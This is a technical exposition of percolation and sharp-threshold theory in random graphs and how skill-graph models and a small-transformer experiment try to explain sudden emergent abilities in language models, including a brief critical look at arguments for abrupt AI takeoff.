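4. A random graph goes from mostly unlinked to mostly linked over a narrow range of edge densities.
5. The ability to do the task therefore appears suddenly, even if training adds links at a steady rate.

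Lubana et al. (2024), in *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, proposed a percolation mechanism for sudden capabilities after training networks on an artificial language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, includes a percolation model in which a capability appears if and only if the regularities a network has learned form a giant component usable for the task.

### From one ability to AI as a whole

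Some writers go further and expect abrupt progress in AI as a whole. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, cites human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time and "that was enough for a giant qualitative gap to open up quite quickly". A passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares general intelligence to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added", though it says the evolutionary evidence only "lightly suggests" such a threshold.

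Other versions of the argument start from AI itself. The post *why i think abrupt ai takeoff* assumes that "takeoff is threshold-based" and concludes that a small improvement in the ability to generalise could trigger it. According to *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, "despite intelligence rising gradually, relevant capabilities can appear suddenly". Its example is Claude Code, a coding tool whose underlying model had improved only incrementally. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) similarly wrote that the models released in November 2025 seemed to have crossed "an invisible capability line".

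These arguments rest on analogy and experience with coding tools and don't use a random graph. The skill-graph models offer a possible mechanism, but only for particular abilities.

### Which skills have to be linked?

Step 3 is about the particular skills that a task needs, while step 4 is about the whole graph. In G(n,p) with average degree c, the giant component contains a share γ of the vertices. Two given vertices are connected with probability about γ², because both have to be in the giant component. For m given vertices, the probability is about γ^m. These probabilities grow continuously with c because γ does.

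The table shows the average degree at which each requirement has a 1%, 50% and 99% chance of being met in a graph with a million skills.

| Requirement | 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two given skills are linked | 1.05 | 1.74 | 5.32 |
| Seven given skills are linked | 1.41 | 2.61 | 6.56 |
| Half of all skills are in one component | 1.382 | 1.386 | 1.391 |
| All skills are linked | 12.3 | 14.2 | 18.4 |

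The threshold for linking two or seven given skills is coarse, because the average degree has to rise about fivefold to cross it, however large the graph is. The Friedgut–Kalai theorem doesn't apply here, because relabelling the vertices would change which skills the task needs. The threshold for getting half of all skills into one component is sharp, but no ordinary task requires that.

So steps 1 to 4 don't imply step 5. To predict that the ability to do a given task appears suddenly, a model needs some other source of abruptness, such as skills that unlock one another or links that form only after many repetitions.

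### Competence from falling loss

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, introduced the graph that the later models adapt. It has skills on one side and texts on the other, and an edge connects each text to every skill needed to understand it. One example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow a causal explanation and know something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that each text needs k skills chosen at random, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the text.

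The theory starts from scaling laws rather than an explanation of how training works. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's prediction loss to its size and the amount of its training data. In the law that Arora and Goyal use, the loss has a constant part of 1.61, which reflects the unpredictability of language itself, and an excess that shrinks with scale. For a very large model, raising the training data from 10^11 to 10^12 tokens (words or pieces of words) lowers the loss from about 1.95 to 1.79. This is a fall of only 8%, but it nearly halves the excess. Arora and Goyal assume that the rate of wrong answers to the questions rises and falls closely with the excess.

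Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the texts. If the mistakes were spread at random, its error rate on every skill would be about θ. But the model has trained on texts from the same graph, so its mistakes could be concentrated on certain skills in some unknown way. Arora and Goyal therefore prove a bound that holds for every possible set of mistaken texts. At least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

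H(θ) < kθ × D(αβ, α),

where β > 1, αβ < 1, and

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ),

D(x, α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)).

The proof uses a union bound, which also shows that q ≤ p_c. If the claim were false, some set containing a fraction α of the skills would receive at least a fraction αβ of the edges from the mistaken texts. With M texts and logarithms to base 2, there are about 2^(H(θ)M) possible sets of mistaken texts. Each set has kθM edges, and the probability that at least a fraction αβ of them lead to a given set of skills is about 2^(−kθM × D(αβ, α)). There are far fewer skills than texts, so the number of possible sets of skills barely affects the bound. Under the condition above, the expected number of pairs of text and skill sets that violate the claim tends to 0.

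If each text uses eight skills and a model makes mistakes on 5% of the texts, then H(θ) is about 0.286 and kθ is 0.4, so D(αβ, α) must exceed 0.716. For α = 20%, this happens once β reaches about 3.3. At least 80% of the skills therefore have an error rate of at most 16.5%. The same calculation for other values of θ gives the following bounds.

| Texts with a mistake | Bound on the error rate for at least 80% of skills |
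|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 16.5% |
| 2.5% | 8.8% |

The bound falls steadily as the model makes fewer mistakes. The theorem does not depend on whether a path connects one skill to another, so it involves no giant component, and it predicts no sudden change. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". They note that performance improves gradually on most tasks but can seem to change quickly when plotted against the logarithm of scale.

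The bound also improves if texts need more skills. With 16 skills per text and mistakes on 5% of texts, the bound is 13% instead of 16.5%. Arora and Goyal infer that models should learn skills better from complex texts than from simple ones, as long as the loss falls equally fast on both.

Their most striking result concerns combinations of skills. If we join the texts at random into groups of t, each group has t times the loss of a single text and needs kt random skills, which we can regard as k random sets of t skills. By the theorem, a model with 1/t of another's excess loss therefore has the same guarantee for sets of t skills as the other has for single skills. A tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the excess loss, so the guarantee extends to pairs of skills after one tenfold increase, to sets of four after two, and to sets of eight after three.

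For example, suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10^10 tokens is good at most of them. A model trained on 10^13 tokens should then be equally good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets, so the training data can include only a tiny fraction of them.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because joining texts adds no new questions. A model can satisfy it by answering separate questions about separate texts, without using all eight skills on one problem. The theorem shows that mistakes become rare across many skills at once, but it does not show that the model can combine those skills.

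### Skills that unlock one another

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) adds a learning process to the same graph. Its simplest learner can learn a skill from a text only if it already has every other skill the text needs. Suppose one text needs only skill A, another needs A and B, and a third needs B, C and D. The learner gets A from the first text and can then get B from the second, but it learns nothing from the third because it still lacks both C and D. Decoders for some error-correcting codes work the same way, filling in a missing symbol whenever it is the only one missing from a check.

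The number of skills in a text follows a Poisson distribution with mean s. The quantity that increases with training is R, the number of training texts divided by the number of skills. Let u be the share of skills that remain unlearned after the learner has gone through the texts as many times as it needs. A text teaches a given skill if it contains no other unlearned skill, which has probability e^(−su). Each skill appears in sR texts on average, so, for a large number of skills,

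u = exp(−sR e^(−su)).

Solving for R gives

R = e^(su) ln(1/u)/s.

Learning starts at u = 1, and u falls until it reaches a solution. For s = 4, the right-hand side rises as u falls from 1, peaks at 1.47 when u is about 0.70, and then drops before rising again. Learning stops with about 70% of the skills unlearned if R is just below 1.47, but if R is just above it, learning continues until only about 0.3% are unlearned, because each newly learned skill makes enough other texts usable to keep the process going.

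| Average skills per text, s | Threshold in R | Skills learned just below it | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% | More than 99.99% |

For s = 4, the probability that the learner fails to understand a new text drops from 94% to about 1%. Unlike γ, the share of learned skills jumps in the limit of many skills.

The share of learned skills jumps only if the texts are complex enough. At the peak, the derivative of the right-hand side is zero, so su ln(1/u) = 1. Since u ln(1/u) is at most 1/e, there is a jump only if s, the number of skills per text, is greater than e, or about 2.72. With two skills per text, the share grows continuously, from 57% at R = 1 to 70% at R = 1.1.

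The threshold of about 1.5 texts per skill applies to texts with four skills on average and to a learner that can pick up only one new skill at a time. This figure is the total number of texts divided by the total number of skills, so with four skills per text, each skill appears in about six texts. Liao and colleagues also consider a learner that can pick up two new skills from one text, for which the steep fall in errors comes at only about 0.5 texts per skill.

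The giant component enters at a later stage. After training, Liao and colleagues link two learned skills if they appear in the same text. Each skill is in sR texts on average, each of these texts contains s other skills on average, and the learner knows a share 1 − u of them. As in the branching process for an ordinary random graph, a giant component exists if the average number of new skills reached from each one exceeds 1:

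s²R(1 − u) > 1.

If texts contain only one skill on average, skills are easy to learn but rarely appear together, and the giant component forms only when R reaches about 1.5. This value is close to the learning threshold for s = 4 by coincidence. With five skills per text, the giant component grows to include nearly all the skills at about R = 2.5, when the learner acquires most of them. The formula treats skills as independently acquired, and it disagreed with simulations when texts had only one or two skills on average.

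A two-stage version represents fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on specialised texts. Each specialised skill has some basic skills as prerequisites. With an average of three skills per text in both stages and three prerequisites per specialised skill, each stage has a threshold at about one text per skill. Below the general stage's threshold, adding specialised texts achieves very little. A developer could therefore see almost no improvement however much specialised data they added, then a sudden improvement after switching to a better general model.

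### Levels of skill

Liao and colleagues' threshold depends on the amount of training text but not on the size of the model. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, include both. In their theory, a model learns concepts from texts by the same unlocking process, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its size. From this they derive the rule that model size and training data should grow in proportion as the computing budget increases, which other researchers had found by experiment.

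In Nayak and Varshney's framework, skills are built from concepts and arranged in levels, with skills at one level as prerequisites for those at the next. Two skills at the same level are linked if the language model has all the prerequisites of both and the concepts behind them have appeared together often enough in its training texts. They treat each level as a random graph in which every pair of skills is linked with probability p. They also assume that if a language model has seen enough texts that combine skill A with skill B, and enough that combine B with C, it can combine A with C.

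For each level, the equation for the giant component gives γ as a function of p. A task that needs m skills from one level succeeds if they are all in the giant component, so its accuracy is at least γ^m. Nayak and Varshney's plot of this accuracy against model size looks like a step.

The step comes partly from the giant component and partly from how quickly p changes with the amount of training text. As the table of requirements showed, p must increase almost fivefold to raise the probability that seven given skills are linked from 1% to 99%. But a small increase in text can change p a lot, because two skills are linked only if they appear together a minimum number of times. In Nayak and Varshney's numerical example, which has 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, this minimum rises from about 1 at the lowest level to about 1,100 at the highest.

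Suppose that the number of joint appearances follows a Poisson distribution and that the model has all the prerequisites. At the highest level, accuracy on a seven-skill task then rises from 1% to 99% as the average number of joint appearances increases by less than 2%. At level 50, where the minimum is about 33, the same rise takes an increase of about 11%. Most of the abruptness therefore comes from the cutoff on the number of joint appearances, as in the majority property. Requiring prerequisites adds to it. At level 64, for example, two skills have 12 prerequisites between them, so the probability of a link is proportional to the twelfth power of the γ for the level below.

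The three theories use different mathematics.

| Theory | What is random | What changes with scale | Main tool | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Goyal | The skills each text needs | The share of texts with mistakes | Union bound | Steady improvement |
| Liao and colleagues | The skills each text needs, and how many | Training texts per skill, R | Equation for the unlocking process | A jump in learned skills if texts average more than 2.72 skills |
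| Nayak and Varshney | Links from texts to concepts and between skills | The link probability p at each level | Equation for γ | A steep rise at each level |

None of the three uses the general theorems about thresholds, either to show that a change is abrupt (the Friedgut–Kalai theorem and Friedgut's theorem) or to find where it happens (the Park–Pham theorem). Each derives its own curve from a specific random graph, so its conclusions depend on the details of that graph.

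### Averaging over many thresholds

A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, usually covers many abilities. Suppose each ability appears all at once when the model reaches a certain scale, called that ability's threshold. The overall score is then the share of questions that test abilities whose thresholds the model has passed. If the benchmark tests a hundred abilities equally and their thresholds are well separated, the score rises in a hundred steps of one percentage point, which would look smooth on most graphs. The score jumps only if many thresholds are close together.

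Nayak and Varshney's model has 100 levels, and its tasks need between two and seven skills, with each number equally likely. In one version, task levels follow a binomial distribution centred on level 50, so about 96% of tasks are between levels 40 and 60. The minimum number of joint appearances rises about fourfold over this range, from 16 to 67. Different tasks therefore become possible at quite different scales, and overall accuracy rises smoothly even though accuracy at each level rises steeply.

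In another version, 40% of the tasks are centred on level 20, 40% on level 60 and 20% on level 95. These levels require about 4, 67 and 770 joint appearances, so a model has to grow a great deal between groups. Accuracy rises to about 40%, plateaus, rises to about 80%, and plateaus again before the final rise.

Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may be a sign that more emergent abilities will follow. In their example this is true by construction, because they put 20% of the tasks at level 95. Scores on a real benchmark could also stop improving because the remaining questions have wrong answer keys, or because answering them requires something that scaling doesn't provide. The height of a plateau shows how many questions remain, but not how much larger a model must be to answer them.

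Averaging can also explain why prediction loss falls smoothly. Nayak and Varshney cite an earlier theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues in which each text needs a single skill and a model learns each skill all at once. For example, suppose that the k-th most common skill appears in a share of texts proportional to k^(−1.3) and that the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the share of texts that need an unlearned skill is roughly proportional to n^(−0.3), a smooth power law made up entirely of sudden steps. Learning ten times as many skills therefore halves that share.

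This smoothing happens only if the thresholds are spread out, and they may not be. Liao and colleagues extend their model to several subjects, with texts that need skills from more than one of them. Learning a skill in one subject then makes texts usable for learning skills in another. In their two-subject example, this aligns the thresholds, so both sets of skills appear at the same time. Scores on a benchmark covering both subjects would then jump too.

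The same question applies to the further inference that AI as a whole will progress abruptly. Suppose scientific research consists of 100 kinds of task. If AI goes from doing five of them to doing 15, people still do the other 85, and research speeds up without a sudden handover. An abrupt change would require AI to become capable of many of these tasks at nearly the same time, or one of them to matter far more than the rest.

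### Extensions to data and reasoning

In the later paper *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) applies percolation theory to the data instead of the model's skills. Brill treats the data as a random lattice and sorts the features a network learns into three types by their role in that lattice. The goal is to make a network's internal features easier to interpret, not to predict sudden abilities.

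*From Approximation to Emergence* includes a threshold that doesn't involve a graph. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt. The result is for a simplified network trained on linear prediction problems, in the limit where the number of different training tasks and the number of input variables both tend to infinity. If there are too few tasks relative to variables, the network memorises them, but with enough tasks it learns to solve new ones.

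*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the theory of skill levels to models that reason before answering. It represents reasoning as a random walk over the skills the model has learned, and derives the probability of success and the compute required for several ways of organising the walk. In this theory, reasoning can make an ability emerge even when performance has stopped improving with model size. So a model may improve suddenly by getting better at using the links already in its skill graph, without forming new ones.

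The theory of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also covers two ways of combining repeated attempts at a question, which correspond exactly to the simple graph properties used to introduce the subject. In best-of-N, a checker picks out a correct answer if there is one, so success requires at least one correct attempt, just as one of those properties requires at least one edge. In majority voting between two possible answers, success requires more than half of the attempts to be correct.

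With best-of-N sampling, where a perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one, the success rate over 101 independent attempts rises from 1% to 99% as single-attempt accuracy rises about 450-fold, from 0.01% to 4.5%. With majority voting over the same number of attempts, it rises from 1% to 99% as single-attempt accuracy goes from 39% to 61%. A model whose individual answers improve gradually can therefore improve abruptly under majority voting, but only around the point where half its attempts are correct.

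## Do the theorems survive when their assumptions fail?

The general threshold theorems concern a property of N coordinates, such as possible edges or coin flips. They assume that each coordinate is present independently with the same probability p, and that adding a coordinate never destroys the property. The Friedgut–Kalai theorem also assumes a symmetry that makes all the coordinates equivalent. Sharpness is defined only in the limit of large N. A language model's skills are unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly.

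Some of the theorems have versions with weaker assumptions. For others, a simple example shows that the conclusion can fail when the assumptions do. These results suggest how a model's abilities might develop if its skills behaved like random coordinates, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### When a few coordinates matter most

The dictator is the property that one chosen coordinate is present, and it has probability p. Its probability therefore rises from 1% to 99% only as p rises from 0.01 to 0.99, however many other coordinates there are.

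Less extreme cases can be partly abrupt. Suppose 10,000 voters have one vote each, another voter has 5,000 votes, and each votes yes with probability p. If the large voter votes yes, a motion needs more than 2,500 of the other votes to pass, and otherwise it needs more than 7,500. The probability of passing jumps from almost 0 to about 1/4 at p = 0.25, equals p until p = 0.75, and then jumps from 3/4 to almost 1.

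If the large voter has only 100 votes, the change is nearly as abrupt as in an equal vote. The probability of passing rises from 1% to 99% between p = 0.485 and p = 0.515, compared with 0.488 and 0.512 without the large voter. The large voter still decides the outcome 68% of the time at p = 1/2, but a single coordinate makes the rise gradual only if it stays influential over a wide range of p.

Bourgain's theorem doesn't require symmetry. It guarantees a sharp threshold if no small set of coordinates can noticeably raise the property's probability. That condition fails when an ability depends on a few indispensable skills, because having those skills raises its probability a lot. Suppose an ability needs three particular skills and more than half of 10,000 others, and a model has each skill independently with probability p. The probability of the ability jumps from almost 0 to about 1/8 around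 p = 0.5, then rises as p³. It reaches 50% at p = 0.79 and 99% at p = 0.997.

### Coordinates with a common cause

Dependence can destroy a sharp threshold even if all the coordinates are equivalent. Suppose we choose either p − 1/6 or p + 1/6 with equal chances, then flip 10,000 coins that each land heads with that probability. As p increases, the probability of a majority of heads rises from almost 0 to 1/2 near p = 1/3, where p + 1/6 passes 1/2, and from 1/2 to almost 1 near p = 2/3, where p − 1/6 passes 1/2. The window in which it rises from 1% to 99% is 0.35 wide, and adding more coins never makes it narrower than 1/3.

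Graham and Grimmett (2005), in *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures*, use the coins at p = 1/2 to show that influence can have two meanings. One is the probability that a given coin is pivotal, which is only about 10^(−258) here because the other coins almost never split evenly. The other is conditional influence, which is how much the probability of a majority differs depending on whether the coin landed heads or tails. A head is evidence for the higher value, so the probability of a majority is 2/3 given heads and 1/3 given tails, a difference of 1/3. The two kinds of influence are equal when the coordinates are independent.

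Graham and Grimmett proved that the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial holds for conditional influence whenever the coordinates are monotonic. This means that the presence of some coordinates never makes another one less likely. If f is the probability of a monotone property, some coordinate then has conditional influence at least

c × min(f, 1 − f) × (log N)/N.

The proof generates the coordinates one at a time from independent random numbers, including each coordinate with its conditional probability given the earlier ones. Raising any of these numbers can only add coordinates, so the property is also monotone in the numbers, and the influence theorem for general product spaces applies. Moving a coordinate to the front of the order then shows that its conditional influence is at least as large as the influence of its random number.

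To turn this into a result about thresholds, we need a way to vary p. Graham and Grimmett start with fixed monotonic probabilities and multiply the probability of each outcome by p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), where k is the number of coordinates present. They then rescale the results to add up to 1. Let X_i be 1 if coordinate i is present and 0 if not, and let g be 1 if the property holds and 0 if not. The slope is

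f′(p) = Σ Cov(X_i, g) / (p(1 − p)),

where Cov is the covariance. This replaces the Russo–Margulis lemma. If the coordinates are equivalent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the window is again at most of order 1/log N.

The coins with a common cause are monotonic, since each head makes the higher value more likely. If we start with the values 1/3 and 2/3 and change p by reweighting, the probability of a majority rises from 1% to 99% while p increases by only 0.0007, compared with 0.023 for independent coins. Reweighting slightly favours each additional head, and over 10,000 coins this is enough to make the higher value almost certain. But the theorem covers only reweighting. If we instead shift both values upwards by the same amount, the probability rises in two widely separated steps.

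Similarly, if an early random event in training helped or hindered all of a model's skills together, the share of training runs that produce a given ability could rise in two steps, even if the ability appeared abruptly in each run. It is also unclear what p should stand for in training, and the coin example shows that different choices can give very different curves.

### Decision trees and the random-cluster model

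The random-cluster model is a standard example of a network with dependent edges. It starts from ordinary percolation and multiplies each outcome's probability by q for every component. An edge then has probability p if other edges connect its two ends, and p/(p + q(1 − p)) if they don't. With q = 2 and p = 1/2, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3. The edges are monotonic for every q ≥ 1, and independent when q = 1. Graham and Grimmett's theorem limits the window to order q/log N for a property that treats all the edges of a symmetric network alike.

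On the two-dimensional grid, they used this to show that above p = √q/(1 + √q), large rectangles probably contain a path that crosses them the short way. To prove that this value is the critical probability, they also needed paths that cross the long way, which they could not establish. Vincent Beffara and Hugo Duminil-Copin later completed the proof for every q ≥ 1, partly by using the influence theorem.

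Duminil-Copin, Raoufi and Tassion (2017), in *Sharp phase transition for the random-cluster and Potts models via decision trees*, found a shorter proof that also works in higher dimensions. A decision tree is a procedure that examines coordinates one at a time until it knows whether the property holds. Its choice of the next coordinate can depend on what it has already found. Let δ_i be the probability that it examines coordinate i. Then

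f(1 − f) ≤ Σ δ_i Cov(X_i, g).

Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio proved this inequality for independent coordinates in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, and Duminil-Copin and colleagues later extended it to monotonic ones. For independent coordinates, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the influence, so if no δ_i exceeds δ, the total influence is at least f(1 − f)/(p(1 − p)δ). The probability must therefore rise steeply if we can determine the outcome while rarely looking at any particular coordinate.

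To test the tribes property with 710 tribes of ten coins, we can take the tribes in random order and examine each tribe's coins in random order until we find a tail. We stop the whole search if a tribe is all heads. At p = 1/2 this takes about 1,024 of the 7,100 coins on average, so δ is about 0.144. The inequality then gives a total influence of at least 6.9, which is also the true value to this accuracy. The method is much less useful for the majority of 10,000 coins. Any procedure has to examine nearly all the coins, so the bound is about 1, while the true total influence is about 80.

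For percolation, let θ_n be the probability that a given vertex is connected to some vertex at distance n. Any path that far has to pass through every smaller distance k. Duminil-Copin and colleagues therefore choose k at random and explore only the components that contain a vertex at distance k. If long connections are rare, this procedure rarely examines any particular edge. Up to a constant, the resulting inequality is

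θ_n′ ≥ nθ_n / (θ_0 + θ_1 + … + θ_(n−1)).

If the sum in the denominator stays bounded as n grows, the logarithm of θ_n rises with density at a rate proportional to n, so θ_n is exponentially small in n at any lower density. Duminil-Copin and colleagues used this to prove that θ_n falls exponentially with n below the critical point, for every q ≥ 1 and every network that looks the same from each vertex. Just above the critical point, the probability that a vertex belongs to an infinite cluster is at least a constant times the distance from that point.

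### Points in space

A random geometric graph has n random points as its vertices and an edge between any two points within distance r of each other. The edges are dependent because two points close to a third are probably close to each other. The proof that every monotone property of G(n,p) has a threshold takes the union of independent copies of the graph. That proof doesn't work here because the union of independent random geometric graphs is no longer a geometric graph.

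Narayanan (2026), in *Thresholds for geometric graphs*, instead moves the points with maps that preserve volume and stretch distances by at most a constant factor. If a property has a fixed positive probability at radius r, a few of these maps turn almost any arrangement of points into one with the property. The original arrangement must then have the property at a radius a constant factor larger than r. This proves that every monotone property has a threshold for points in a cube or on a sphere or torus. Narayanan leaves open which of these thresholds are sharp.

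The result fails for points in two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. With 10,000 points, consider the property that some component has at least 5,034 vertices. Once r is about 0.003, the points in each interval almost certainly form one component, and the two components stay separate until r reaches 1. While r grows more than 300-fold between these values, the property holds only if one interval received at least 5,034 points, which has a probability of about 50%. With more points, and a cutoff that exceeds half of them by a fixed number of standard deviations, that factor of 300 grows without limit, so the property has no threshold at all.

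Dependence can also make a coarse threshold sharp. In G(n,p) the threshold for needing more than two colours is coarse because short odd cycles, such as triangles, can appear over a wide range of densities. *Thresholds for colouring the random Borsuk graph* (Acitores Montero, Irlbeck and colleagues, 2026) studies random points on a sphere, with an edge between two points if they are within an angle α of being opposite. Two steps along edges lead back almost to the starting point, so an odd cycle can close only if the small deviations add up to half a turn, which takes at least π/α edges. So there are no short odd cycles when α is small, and the threshold for needing more than two colours is sharp in two or more dimensions.

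### Unequal edge probabilities

In G(n,p) every vertex has the same average number of edges, but in many real networks a few vertices have far more than the rest. In *The phase transition in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2005), Bollobás, Janson and Riordan give each vertex a type and let the probability of an edge depend on the types of its two ends. If there are finitely many types, we can write a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the average number of type-j neighbours of a type-i vertex. The giant component appears when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix passes 1.

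For example, suppose 10% of the vertices are popular, and each vertex is ten times as likely to have an edge to a given popular vertex as to a given ordinary one. The giant component then appears at an average degree of 0.33 instead of 1.

| Average degree | Giant's share with equal probabilities | Giant's share with 10% popular vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 36% |
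| 2 | 80% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

The giant appears earlier because the popular vertices are mostly connected to one another, but it then grows more slowly because the ordinary vertices have few edges. When each graph is 10% above its own threshold, the giant contains 3.8% of the vertices, compared with 17.6% in G(n,p). Bollobás and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the edge probabilities, the giant initially grows fastest relative to the threshold when all vertices have the same average degree.

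We can also fix the degree of every vertex and choose a random graph with those degrees. Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed showed that a giant component exists if

Σ d(d − 2) > 0,

where the sum runs over the degrees d of all the vertices, and that there is none if the sum is negative. Following a random edge leads to a vertex with probability proportional to its degree d. This uses up one edge and provides d − 1 new ones, so the number of edges left to explore changes by d − 2. The condition states that this change is positive on average. *An old approach to the giant component problem* (2012) describes how the giant's share of the vertices is again the survival probability of a branching process.

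For example, if 90% of the vertices have one edge and the other 10% have four, the average of d(d − 2) is −0.1 and there is no giant component. If the 10% have five edges instead, the average is 0.6 and a giant component contains about 28% of the vertices.

The theorem also has technical conditions, and *How to determine if a random graph with a fixed degree sequence* (2016) notes that researchers had developed many variants for cases these conditions exclude. Without them, a single vertex of very large degree can make the theorem's conclusion false. Suppose that in a graph with a million vertices, one vertex has 2,001 edges and all the others have one. The sum is then 3,000,000, but the largest component has only 2,002 vertices, because the large vertex's neighbours have no other edges.

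The order in which vertices arrive also affects the threshold. In *Are randomly grown graphs really random?*, Callaway, Hopcroft and colleagues add one vertex at each step and then, with probability δ, an edge between two random vertices. The average degree is 2δ, and the giant component appears at δ = 1/8. For an otherwise random graph with the same degrees, Molloy and Reed's condition puts the threshold at δ = 1/4. The grown graph has a dense core of old vertices, which had time to link to one another while the graph was small.

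Simulations and numerical calculations suggested that the giant in the grown graph starts extremely slowly, and Bollobás and colleagues proved that its share is roughly

exp(−1.11/√(δ − 1/8)).

At 10% above the threshold, the share is about 0.005%. The share and all its derivatives are zero at the threshold, so its curve has no corner there, unlike the curve for G(n,p).

The threshold can vanish when degrees are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few vertices have an enormous number of edges. In one example that Bollobás and colleagues discuss, an edge joins vertices i and j with probability c/√(ij), which gives an average degree of about 4c. In the limit of a large graph, a giant component exists for every c > 0. For small c, its share of the vertices is about 3.05 × e^(−1/(2c)), which is 2% at an average degree of 0.4, 0.014% at 0.2 and about six in a billion at 0.1. In a graph with a million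 vertices, the giant component would therefore seem to appear gradually at some positive density, although the limit has no threshold.

Some skills are useful for far more texts than others. If training links skills mainly through the most common ones, a giant component could form early and grow slowly, adding rare skills last.

### Properties that more edges can destroy

Without monotonicity, a property can appear and then disappear. For example, the largest component in a large graph G(n,p) contains between 10% and 50% of the vertices only if the average degree is between about 1.054 and 1.386. This property appears abruptly at the lower value and disappears as abruptly at the higher one.

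Other properties never become likely. One example is having a triangle that forms a component on its own. If the average degree is c, the expected number of such triangles is about c³e^(−3c)/6. Adding edges creates triangles but also connects them to the rest of the graph, so the expected number is largest at c = 1, where it is only 0.008. This property therefore has no critical probability.

The Russo–Margulis lemma also fails, because adding an edge can now destroy the property. The slope is the average number of edges whose presence would create the property minus the average number whose presence would destroy it. For the property of having an odd number of heads, every coin is pivotal in every outcome, so with 10,000 coins the total influence is 10,000. But at p = 1/2 a head is as likely to destroy the property as to create it, so the slope is zero.

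A task might similarly need one condition that becomes more likely as p rises and another that becomes less likely. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of meeting both conditions is at most the product of their separate probabilities. When those two probabilities always sum to 1, the product never exceeds 1/4.

If learning some skills can damage others, through forgetting or interference, a model may lose an ability with further training, and the threshold theorems don't rule this out.

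### How large is large enough?

Even when all its assumptions hold, the Friedgut–Kalai theorem gives only a weak bound for systems of moderate size. It bounds the width of the window by a constant times 1/log N, where N is the number of coordinates. The factor 1/log N is 0.109 for N = 10^4 and 0.054 for N = 10^8. Squaring N only halves this factor, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10^43 coordinates. Some large systems do have wide windows. With about 2.9 million tribes of 22 coins, or 64 million coins in total, the probability of the tribes property rises from 1% to 99% as p goes from 0.41 to 0.54.

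In a skill graph, N is the number of possible links. Each level in Nayak and Varshney's numerical example has 499,500 possible links, so 1/log N is 0.076. The giant component appears at a link probability of about 0.001, so the theorem's bound is far too wide to show whether any change near that probability is sudden.

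## Do trained networks show these thresholds?

The general theorems are too weak to show whether a network of realistic size has a sharp threshold, so experiments are needed. A steep curve alone is weak evidence for percolation, because scoring rules, slow searches for a solution and limited capacity can all produce one. But a percolation model also predicts how the location of the rise changes as the underlying graph grows, and researchers have tested this prediction in at least one kind of network.

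### Percolation in a small transformer

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language. Its sentences follow a grammar and rules about which properties each entity can have. In English, for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The main version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences show only 15% of the valid pairs.

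We can draw this as a bipartite graph, with entities on one side, properties on the other and an edge for each pair in the training data. Suppose the network is trained on the facts that men can be stoic, lawyers can be stoic and men can walk. A path then leads from "lawyer" to "walk", so the network could infer that lawyers can walk. Once a giant component forms, such paths connect a large share of the valid pairs.

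In a graph with E entities, K properties and edge probability p, each entity connects to about pK properties, and each property connects to about pE entities. Two steps along edges therefore lead from one entity to about p²EK others. The giant component appears when this number passes 1, which happens at p = 1/√(EK). The graph then has about √(EK) edges, or about 4,000 for 900 entities and 18,000 properties. If training adds edges at a steady rate, the number of training steps before the transition should be proportional to √(EK).

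The networks wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, their accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to almost 100%. Accuracy on descriptive properties, such as being tall, stayed a little above the 10% expected from guessing and began to climb only after several thousand steps. It eventually reached 30 to 35%, more than the 20% at most that the networks could have reached by memorising the pairs in the training sentences.

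Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 different numbers of properties, from 14,800 to 38,800, using three random seeds. The square-root rule predicts that the upturn takes 1.6 times as many steps with the largest number as with the smallest. When they divided the number of steps by √K, the curves for descriptive properties turned upwards at about the same place, as predicted. The exponent stayed at about 0.5 when they doubled the number of entities.

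The related task of putting a scrambled descriptive sentence back in order did not fit, even though it also requires the networks to know which properties go with which entities. Its transition moved in proportion to K^1.5, a 4.2-fold delay over the same range. With 1,800 entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either value.

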